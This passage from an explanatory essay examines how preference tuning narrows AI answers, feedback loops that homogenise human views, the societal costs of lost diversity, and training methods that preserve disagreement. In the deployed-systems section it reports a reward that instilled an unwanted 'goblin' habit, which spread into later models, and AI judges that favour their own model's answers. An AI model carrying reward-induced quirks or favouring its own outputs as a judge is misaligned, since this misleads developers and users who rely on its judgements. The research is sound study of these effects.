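However, learning is very slow when only a small share of the data is real. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error shrinks as fast as it would with real data alone, but above half it shrinks more slowly. This set-up implies that with 90% synthetic data, halving the squared error in the mean eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds, instead of twice as many. Synthetic data still makes up less than half of the web as a whole.

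Turgeman and Tirer assume that real data always come from the same distribution. Homogenization could violate this assumption, because people who have absorbed an assistant's habits produce less varied data than they once did.

Preference tuning also makes the text loop different from these models, in which each generation is trained to reproduce its training data faithfully. In the typicality bias example, two equally good jokes appeared in a 60/40 ratio before tuning and 94/6 afterwards. Suppose people always tell them 60/40, assistants write 35% of new text, and each base model trains only on new text. The less common joke's share then falls from 40% to 28% in the next base model's training data. Tuning reduces its share of that model's output to about 0.2%, which brings its share of the following base model's training data to 26%. The decline practically stops there, because people write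 65% of the text and still tell the less common joke 40% of the time. If people start to copy the assistants' choice of joke, the decline continues.

Filtering AI text out of training data can't fully prevent this feedback. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, but its substance would still come from ChatGPT.

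### When users' tastes change too

The formula for ideal preference tuning shows how repeated judgements could compound. If each new model starts where the last one finished, and raters' tastes stay the same, $n$ rounds of tuning give

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Tuning for $n$ rounds gives the same result as a single round with $\beta/n$. If 55% of raters prefer one of two equally likely answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the preferred answer 88% of the time after one round and 98% after two. A developer who trains a new base model on fresh human text interrupts this process.

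*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also lets users' preferences change. In its model, users repeatedly choose the outputs they like best, the developer trains the next model on those choices, and users' preferences drift towards what the new model produces. If the developer uses no other data, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually becomes the only one produced, and users come to prefer it. If enough of the training data comes from a fixed reference set, the system always settles at the same mixture of outputs, wherever it started.

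They tried this with an image model that generates ten kinds of object. With simulated users who at first wanted only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With users who wanted cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of the training images were reference images, each of the ten kinds stayed close to 10%. When 50% were reference images, four kinds that the users hadn't asked for fell to between 6% and 8%.

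Changing tastes probably contributed little to the takeover. The simulated users wanted a single kind of image from the start, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Varying that rate did not change the basic outcome. Selection by a fixed taste can produce the same collapse, so the experiment doesn't show that changing tastes add much to it. The experiment also represents all users by one set of preferences. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that selecting outputs by several different preferences can prevent the collapse.

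### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such a loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In their model, $n$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements, tells the AI their current belief, and hears the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report greater confidence, which the AI's next summary repeats to them.

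Let $a$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and $h$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group almost certainly never reaches the truth if

$$n\,a\,h > 1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The threshold is lower for larger groups, but Qiu and colleagues note that $a$ and $h$ would probably shrink too, so millions of users might not pass it easily. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief is. Early errors in a large group could mostly cancel out, leaving everyone overconfident in an estimate close to the truth. The result depends on people never learning that the AI's answer partly echoes their own beliefs.

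Qiu and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1 Nano, that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions to consult and trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. An authority that only averaged opinions would not push a balanced group to an extreme, so the language model's own tendencies probably played a part.

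For evidence from real use, the researchers measured how varied the concepts were in users' messages to ChatGPT in the WildChat dataset. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active users, version changes were also associated with lower variety in all six analyses, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

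Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different tasks. The messages also show what people ask about rather than what they believe. A more direct test would compare updates trained on new human data with updates that were not. If the feedback loop is responsible, only the first kind should reduce variety.

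### Knowledge collapse

Unlike a model trained on whatever data it is given, people can choose whether to use what an assistant offers. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates this choice. People can pay full price to learn from the whole range of knowledge, or pay less for AI answers that come mostly from the centre of it. What they learn becomes public knowledge, which the simulation estimates from the 100 most recent contributions. When AI answers are 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

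This result holds only if AI answers leave out rare knowledge and people underestimate what they miss. Preference tuning could make AI answers leave out more of that knowledge, but Peterson did not estimate the discount or the narrowing from how real assistants affect their users.

Knowledge could shrink even if an assistant's answers were perfectly varied. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. Good AI advice removes their reason to make that effort, so shared knowledge grows more slowly and may eventually disappear. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the outcome depends on how much people cut back their effort, which Acemoglu and his coauthors did not measure. It also questions their assumption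 that AI cannot create general knowledge.

How people respond to bad advice also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves, copy others or copy an AI that tracked the population's average. Easy copying did not make the population better off in the long run, because copiers depend on others to keep learning. The population did benefit when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

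### Experiments with people in the loop

The closest test with real people is Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

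A new group then did the task with the classifier. Each time, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. Before working with the AI, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3% of their first answers, and in 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias rather than just copying individual answers. When people took the place of the AI in the same chain, the bias did not grow.

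The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced a 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, the classifier is right most often when it always chooses the more common label.

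Part of the effect came from how people saw the AI, since their bias increased less when the researchers presented its answers as another person's. An accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the feedback loop does not by itself create bias.

The experiment showed that a bias can pass from people to an AI and back to people. It did not train a second AI on responses from the people the first had influenced, so it does not show that the bias would keep growing. It also studied a shared bias in judging faces rather than the variety of ideas or opinions, and the classifier had no preference tuning.

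### Loops in deployed systems

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a feedback loop in the company's own products. It reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

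The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same task. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples with these words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

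This is good evidence that a reward can create a habit that later models learn from earlier models' answers. OpenAI did not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so it is unclear how much of the increase they caused. The loop also ran inside the company's training process and did not depend on users coming to like goblins.

There is also evidence for some parts of the judge loop. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers from their own model higher than other judges did. The study did not compare the judges with doctors, so some of those answers may have deserved the higher rank. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes research in which judges also favoured models that behave like themselves, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges' preferences differ substantially from people's. A developer who tunes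 a model on such judgements may pass the judge's habits on to it. To show a loop, researchers would have to tune several generations in turn, with each model judging answers for the next.

No study has yet shown that a deployed model lost variety because its predecessors had changed what people write or prefer. Such a loss, for example a growing preference for an ordinary phrase or a moderate opinion, would also be much harder to spot than the goblins, which employees noticed because the word was so out of place.

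## What a loss of diversity would cost a society

Someone who needs a good cover letter loses little if a stranger has a similar one. But a jury, a scientific field or an electorate combines many people's judgements, and it can do worse when those judgements become less varied, even if each member's judgement improves. Most arguments that homogenization would be harmful are about such groups, and each depends on a premise that researchers could test.

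### Shared errors

A group's average estimate is often better than most of its members' estimates, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares do not cancel. If $n$ people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, the group's average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. If the errors of 1,000 people correlate at 0.1, they are worth about ten independent people. A million people would also be worth about ten, because the number can never exceed $1/r$. If an assistant raised the correlation to 0.2, the 1,000 people would be worth only five.

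This argument needs evidence that assistants make their users' errors more correlated. Similar wording is not enough, because two people can phrase their forecasts alike and still make different mistakes.

There is good evidence that preference tuning makes models' errors more correlated. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked Tulu 3 models to choose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions, and compared repeated runs of the same model. DPO, a preference-tuning method, raised the correlation between the runs' errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Ten copies of the larger model were equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before DPO and 1.3 afterwards. Using different models helps only somewhat. In *Nine Judges,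 Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

However, DPO also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) gives an approximation for how often a majority vote is right when each voter is right with probability $p$:

$$P_{\mathrm{maj}} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}\;\frac{2p-1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

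Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, a vote among ten copies would be right about 70% of the time before DPO and 78% afterwards, so the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

The balance can also tip the other way. Suppose 1,000 people are each right 60% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.1. Their majority is right about 74% of the time. If an assistant raises each person's accuracy to 70% but the correlation to 0.5, the majority is right about 73% of the time. Everyone has become a better judge, and the group has become very slightly worse. (The formula applies to yes-or-no questions. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with a minority of the votes.)

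*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a hint of this pattern in people. In its experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some used a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to forecast carefully, and others used one instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. The control group used an older model that gave no forecasts. For each group, the table shows the average error of individuals and the error of the median forecast, with and without one question that strongly influenced the results.

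| Assistant | Individuals, all questions | Group median, all questions | Individuals, without one question | Group median, without one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

With all six questions included, neither assistant made the group's forecast less accurate. Without the influential question, people with the biased assistant were still individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast had nearly twice the control group's error. When the researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, so its users probably erred in the same direction. Schoenegger and colleagues did not plan the analysis without that question, and they conclude that the data show no clear effect on group accuracy. The careful assistant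 improved individual forecasts without harming the group's in either analysis, which suggests that sharing a source is much less harmful when the source is good.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for an effect outside the laboratory. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for everyone, so two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no particular misconception. As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues, whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, for instance because some questions are harder than others.

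Spiro found no sign that Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release, beyond what new information would explain. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the later forecasts could date from as early as February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

An assistant that supplies answers might do more harm than one that teaches a method. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a large forecasting tournament and found that pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors.

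Experiments with medical novices complicate this idea. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans with the help of a diagnostic AI, not a chatbot. Help during training led to more shared errors than help during the diagnostic task itself. In a second experiment, however, novices who had received help with earlier cases shared fewer errors when they later worked alone.

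### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that people may have good reason not to protect independent judgement, even though it is valuable. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own process or with a more accurate algorithm available to both.

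Suppose three people apply for a job and only one is good. A firm's own process ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own process | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
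| Its own process | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good applicant, down from 44% when both used their own processes. If the first firm passes over the good applicant, a second firm with its own ranking might still notice them, but one using the same algorithm is more likely to repeat the mistake.

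The theorem requires that, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in a ranking is better on average than the second. It also requires that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, an algorithm that is somewhat better than the firms' own processes can leave both firms worse off, while a nearly perfect one would help them both.

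Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that separate decision-makers are seldom independent anyway, since people share prejudices and information. A single algorithm can also combine many separate judgements. In their hiring simulations, this kind of combined algorithm performed best, separate algorithms came a close second, and one ordinary shared algorithm came third. They add that firms have an incentive to seek information their competitors lack, which limits the harm from monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that in one such hiring market, firms' self-interested choices can halve the total benefit but not reduce it further. It concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

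A reward model already combines many raters' judgements, which helps when the raters make different mistakes but not when they share a misconception. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting enough independent judgements may be impractical.

### Giving up on an idea too soon

Disagreement can also be useful because it keeps people testing different options. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who choose between methods without knowing which works better, and who learn from their own and their colleagues' results. He found that in some settings a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, though it took longer to reach the right conclusion. A good method can look bad after a few unlucky trials. If everyone hears about those trials, everyone may drop the method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the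 mistake.

Philosophers often compare this loss of diversity to the history of stomach ulcers. In the mid-20th century, researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and others did not show until the 1980s that bacteria cause many of them. The best amount of communication varies between simulations, but temporary disagreement helps in many of them.

Hedden and Raghavan consider this the most compelling objection to monoculture, and they prove a version of it. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. Either everyone sees all the results, or separate groups see only their own. Suppose that, given the same early evidence, one group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. If five groups learn separately, the chance that all of them do so is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. In the long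 run, someone who compares the groups' records will almost certainly discover which option is better. But somebody has to make that comparison, and the groups that settled on the worse option still get worse results.

This argument assumes that people who follow an assistant's advice stop trying alternatives. Preference tuning could contribute to this by narrowing a model's recommendations. Suppose 1,000 doctors ask which of two similar treatments to try. A model that splits its recommendations 60/40 sends 400 to the less popular treatment, while one that has narrowed to 98/2 sends 20. Even 20 may be enough to learn from, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that a little randomness, or a few people who ignore the advice, can provide all the exploration a society needs. But in a community of 50 doctors, the narrowed model would send only one to the less popular treatment.

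Variety matters more when the best option changes over time. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) models people who copy successful neighbours while conditions shift. If everyone is closely connected, they all adopt the current best option, and in the long run they do about as well as if they had chosen at random. Separate communities with a few weak links between them keep enough variety to adapt. *Better than Best* finds a similar effect when the problem stays fixed. Groups do better if members copy any solution better than their own than if they always copy the best one available.

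A stronger claim is that variety can matter more than ability. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem under which a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. Suppose a plan has ten flaws and the best reviewer finds eight of them. Ten copies of that reviewer would still find only those eight, while ten weaker reviewers who each find five at random would almost certainly find all ten between them.

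The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions already contain nearly all of its conclusion. Under those assumptions, everyone in the "best" group thinks identically, and somebody in the population can improve on every imperfect solution. Real experts differ from one another, and some problems are too hard for any group of novices, however varied. The theorem therefore doesn't show that diversity beats ability in general. But the assumption of identical thinking is a fair approximation for ten people who all submit the same assistant's first answer.

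### Whose differences disappear

Convergence may also harm some people more than others. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards an assistant's style, the people whose writing least resembles it change the most. A writer who starts five units away moves one unit, while a writer whose style is already close, at one unit away, moves only 0.2 units.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that the people who change least are mostly English-speaking, relatively wealthy and from the Global North. Their review, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in 2026, cites a finding that AI-written college application essays resemble those of affluent applicants, and evidence that voice assistants lead some people to soften their accents. The experiment in which GPT-4o made Indian writers' essays more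 like Americans' fits this pattern.

A base model can have the same bias, but preference tuning could make the loss worse if raters come mainly from dominant groups or if pooled rewards remove minority preferences.

Critics of monoculture in hiring have a related worry, that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the same people will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that 90 firms with one job each will hire 90 people whatever algorithms they use, because once the favourite has taken one job, the next firm must choose someone else. They acknowledge that this depends on each person taking only one job, and that film awards are different because the same actor could win them all. Recommendations for books, arguments or festival foods are more like awards, because if every assistant recommends the same novelist, every reader can choose that novelist and none has to look for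 another.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the majority also loses when people stop hearing a minority's opinions. A minority opinion may be true, or contain part of the truth that the common view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view and hold that view as a prejudice. Mill also thought that people should hear an argument from someone who believes it, which an assistant's summary can't offer.

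Mill was worried about legal and social pressure to keep quiet, and an assistant that seldom mentions an opinion unprompted doesn't silence the people who hold it. His argument applies only if users would otherwise have come across the opinion and don't look for it elsewhere. Researchers could test this by recording which arguments people can explain after months of using an assistant, and comparing them with the arguments that people who rely on search engines, newspapers or friends can explain.

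### The case for convergence

People who welcome convergence can also cite Mill, who expected fewer questions to be disputed as humanity improved and counted that as progress. A society in which nearly everyone accepts that vaccines don't cause autism is less diverse than one evenly split on the question, but it is better off. If assistants give people accurate information they would not have looked up, some convergence is learning, and the evidence that chatbots can moderate opinions would be good news. Mill did regret that people stop debating settled questions, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents. An assistant that argues the other side on request might be one.

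Shared conventions also have value. A reader who knows where to find a paper's main result can spend more effort judging it. Thejaswi and colleagues, who use a model to warn of linguistic monoculture, agree that shared conventions can make writing clearer and reduce errors. They try to separate useful standardization from excessive loss of diversity.

Second-language writers may gain the most. They can use an assistant to correct their grammar so that reviewers of their research judge the findings instead. Hiring managers tend to underestimate candidates with non-native accents, according to research that Hedden and Raghavan cite. If readers have a similar prejudice against non-native prose, making everyone's prose more alike would remove a disadvantage. Critics can answer that it would be fairer to change the prejudice, but an applicant with a deadline can only change their own writing.

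Supporters add that none of this is new. Nineteenth-century French schools taught standard French to children who spoke Breton or Occitan at home, and newspapers, radio and television later spread standard languages further. This gave people access to jobs, books and national politics. Sourati and colleagues agree in their review that communication technology was narrowing linguistic variety before AI, but they argue that a few assistants now reach people worldwide and affect reasoning as well as language. The French example also supports the critics, because Breton and Occitan lost most of their speakers.

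Better individual work may be worth some loss of variety. Most people read only one report on a subject, and they benefit if it is clearer. The loss matters most when someone combines or compares many people's work, as in forecasting, peer review or the search for a new treatment.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about whether the variety that disappears is error or legitimate difference, and many disagreements contain both. People may disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, which is a factual question even if nobody knows the answer, and about how many lost jobs they would accept in exchange for higher wages, which depends on their priorities. Experiments could measure the two separately. Critics would have little to object to if an assistant brought people's factual estimates closer to the evidence and left their priorities as varied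 as before. If it mainly made their priorities more alike, more accurate estimates would not justify the change.

The sides also disagree about whether people who lose their writing style lose some of their way of thinking. Sourati and colleagues argue in their review that linguistic variety reflects deeper differences in how people think. They note that Menominee children in the United States often group animals by shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. This is good evidence that culture affects reasoning, but it doesn't show that changing how someone writes changes how they reason.

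The neuroscientist Adam Green offers more direct but limited evidence. He said in Design Observer's *Suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar* (2026) that students who used AI to write college admissions essays about their lives accepted the results as their own stories. Green concludes that AI is homogenizing how they understand themselves. But a student who approves a flattering essay for an application may still remember their life as before. In the essay experiment by Padmakumar and He, the passages people typed themselves did not become more alike.

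Even critics might accept some risk if a loss of diversity were easy to reverse, but the review by Sourati and colleagues lists reversibility as an open question. Vocabulary can recover quickly, as the fall of "delve" in podcasts suggests, and archives of older text will let developers train models on styles that have gone out of fashion. A dialect that parents no longer teach their children is harder to revive, as is a research tradition whose last experts have retired. A population with an entrenched false belief may not realize that it has anything to correct.

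A loss of diversity can do serious harm even if it is reversible. Doctors eventually returned to the bacterial explanation of ulcers, but for about three decades most patients went without antibiotics that could have cured many of them.

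## Tests of training methods that preserve disagreement

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve more disagreement while keeping the benefits of preference tuning. Some change the training objective, some use several reward models instead of one, and others change the data. In small tests, several of these methods made models' answers more varied with little loss of quality. But those tests measured only the models' answers, so it remains unclear whether people who used such an assistant would write or think less alike.

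### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of model a developer might want when people disagree. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes whatever perspective the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

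The earlier imagined survey about income inequality shows how they differ. In it, 55% of people supported a higher minimum wage, while 20%, 15% and 10% supported the other three policies.

| Kind of pluralism | What a user who asks for the best policy gets | Chance that two users get the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | An overview of all four policies | 100% |
| Steerable | The policy that fits the perspective they name | Depends on what they ask for |
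| Distributional | One policy, which is the minimum wage 55% of the time | 37.5% |

An Overton pluralistic model may have no output diversity, since everyone gets the same overview. Its users can still reach different conclusions because each sees every option. A distributionally pluralistic model's answers vary between users, but each user may see only one side.

Sorensen and colleagues found that tuned models matched human populations less well than base models did. They compared answers to multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B to 0.52 for the tuned version, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. It also rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41, for Alpaca, a LLaMA model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so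 preference tuning is not the only possible cause.

Overton pluralism may fit better with ordinary tuning, because long answers usually mention several views, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But Sorensen and colleagues suspect that raters' preference for assertive answers works against it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarize their answers.

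### A separate weight for variety

Slocum and colleagues call their method soft preference learning. It splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the starting model would seldom give. If $\alpha = \beta$, the two terms together are the usual KL penalty. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the strength of typicality bias.)

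If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the optimum is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In an earlier example, 60% of raters preferred an answer that the starting model gave 10% of the time. Ordinary tuning raised the model's rate to 14% or 87%, depending on $\beta$. Soft preference learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ raised it to 55%, close to the 60% of raters who preferred that answer.

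For a given $\beta$, raising $\alpha$ is like raising the temperature of an ideally tuned model, but it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. More likely answers stay more likely, but by a smaller margin. The method therefore produces far less gibberish than a high token-level temperature does.

Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning by tuning Mistral 7B on the HH-RLHF data. They compared it with DPO on every pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat more careful ways of sampling from the DPO model. When asked for stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model often reused the name "Dr. Amelia" and the same family relationship, while the model tuned with soft preference learning varied both.

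Variety also helped when a model could make many attempts at a hard problem. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest school mathematics problems, soft preference learning did 10% better than DPO. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts. On easy and medium problems, DPO did better.

However, a setting that helps with mathematics may do little to preserve minority opinions. In the mathematics comparison, $\alpha$ was only 1.2 times $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, two answers are equally likely before tuning, and raters split 60/40 between them. The tuned model would then favor the majority answer 97% of the time, compared with 98% under ordinary tuning. Matching the raters' split would require $\alpha = 1$, which is above the range where the models worked best.

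### A target for the mix of viewpoints

Soft preference learning takes its proportions from the raters. With stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, the developer sets them instead. If $q$ is the target mix of perspectives and $p_\pi$ is how often the model expresses each one, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

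where a larger $\gamma$ holds the mix closer to the target. (Dierking and colleagues use the inverses of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.) They prove that the optimal mix is a compromise between the target and the mix $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ that ordinary tuning would produce:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\; q(s)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Suppose ordinary tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce a 98/2 split between two views, and the target is 60/40. The model expresses the majority view 90% of the time with $\gamma = 0.1$ and 68% of the time with $\gamma = 1$.

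Within each view, the method produces answers in the same relative frequencies as ordinary tuning. This preserves the best answers on each side. But if tuning has made every defence of the minimum wage use the same argument, the method doesn't restore the other arguments.

One AI judge checks whether a prompt is relevant to a chosen divide, such as individualism versus collectivism, and another places each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Dierking and colleagues compare the target split with the combined answers to all relevant prompts, to avoid sampling every prompt many times. A model can therefore meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on immigration and the other on taxes, in which case everyone who asks about immigration would still get the same view.

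The researchers tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in two runs. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural divide and set a target for a different divide. In the first run, the model's preference for the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other divide fell from 0.58 to 0.24 (zero is a perfect match). In the second run, the preference for the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Most of that fall in divergence came from the model giving fewer neutral answers, which the target did not include.

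A developer can train a model towards one goal while keeping a mix of views on another subject. The divide that had no target collapsed as usual, so developers have to anticipate which disagreements matter. Dierking and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and have not yet tested whether the method also preserves steerability.

### Several reward models

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward with a small set of weighted reward models that are "pairwise calibrated". For any two answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher should equal the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 60/40, two reward models can match that split if the one with a weight of 0.6 scores the majority's answer higher and the one with a weight of 0.4 scores the other answer higher.

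The developer then tunes a separate model on each reward. Each model may end up giving only the answer its reward scores highest, but an assistant that picks between the models at random, according to their weights, still gives the two answers in a 60/40 ratio. The assistant could also show users an answer from every model or let them choose a model, so the same set of models can support all three kinds of pluralism.

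Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed to reproduce raters' disagreement depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of raters. A number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to keep the average squared error at or below $\varepsilon$. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time and train each on the disagreement that the earlier ones fail to reproduce. On four datasets with several judgements of each pair of answers, sets of two to four reward models usually matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single ranking of the answers could.

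That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. A single ranking has to predict that everyone prefers the same answer, so its squared error on a pair that splits people 60/40 is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can predict 60% for that pair and make no error. The disagreement is lost later, when tuning turns a small difference in scores into a near certainty. Halpern and colleagues had the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not tune models on the rewards.

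Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also use several reward models, but to protect whichever group is worst served. Their method infers groups from raters' choices, trains a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, and maximizes

$$\min_u \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In one test, a majority of raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model tuned on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method served such groups better than existing methods did in experiments with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

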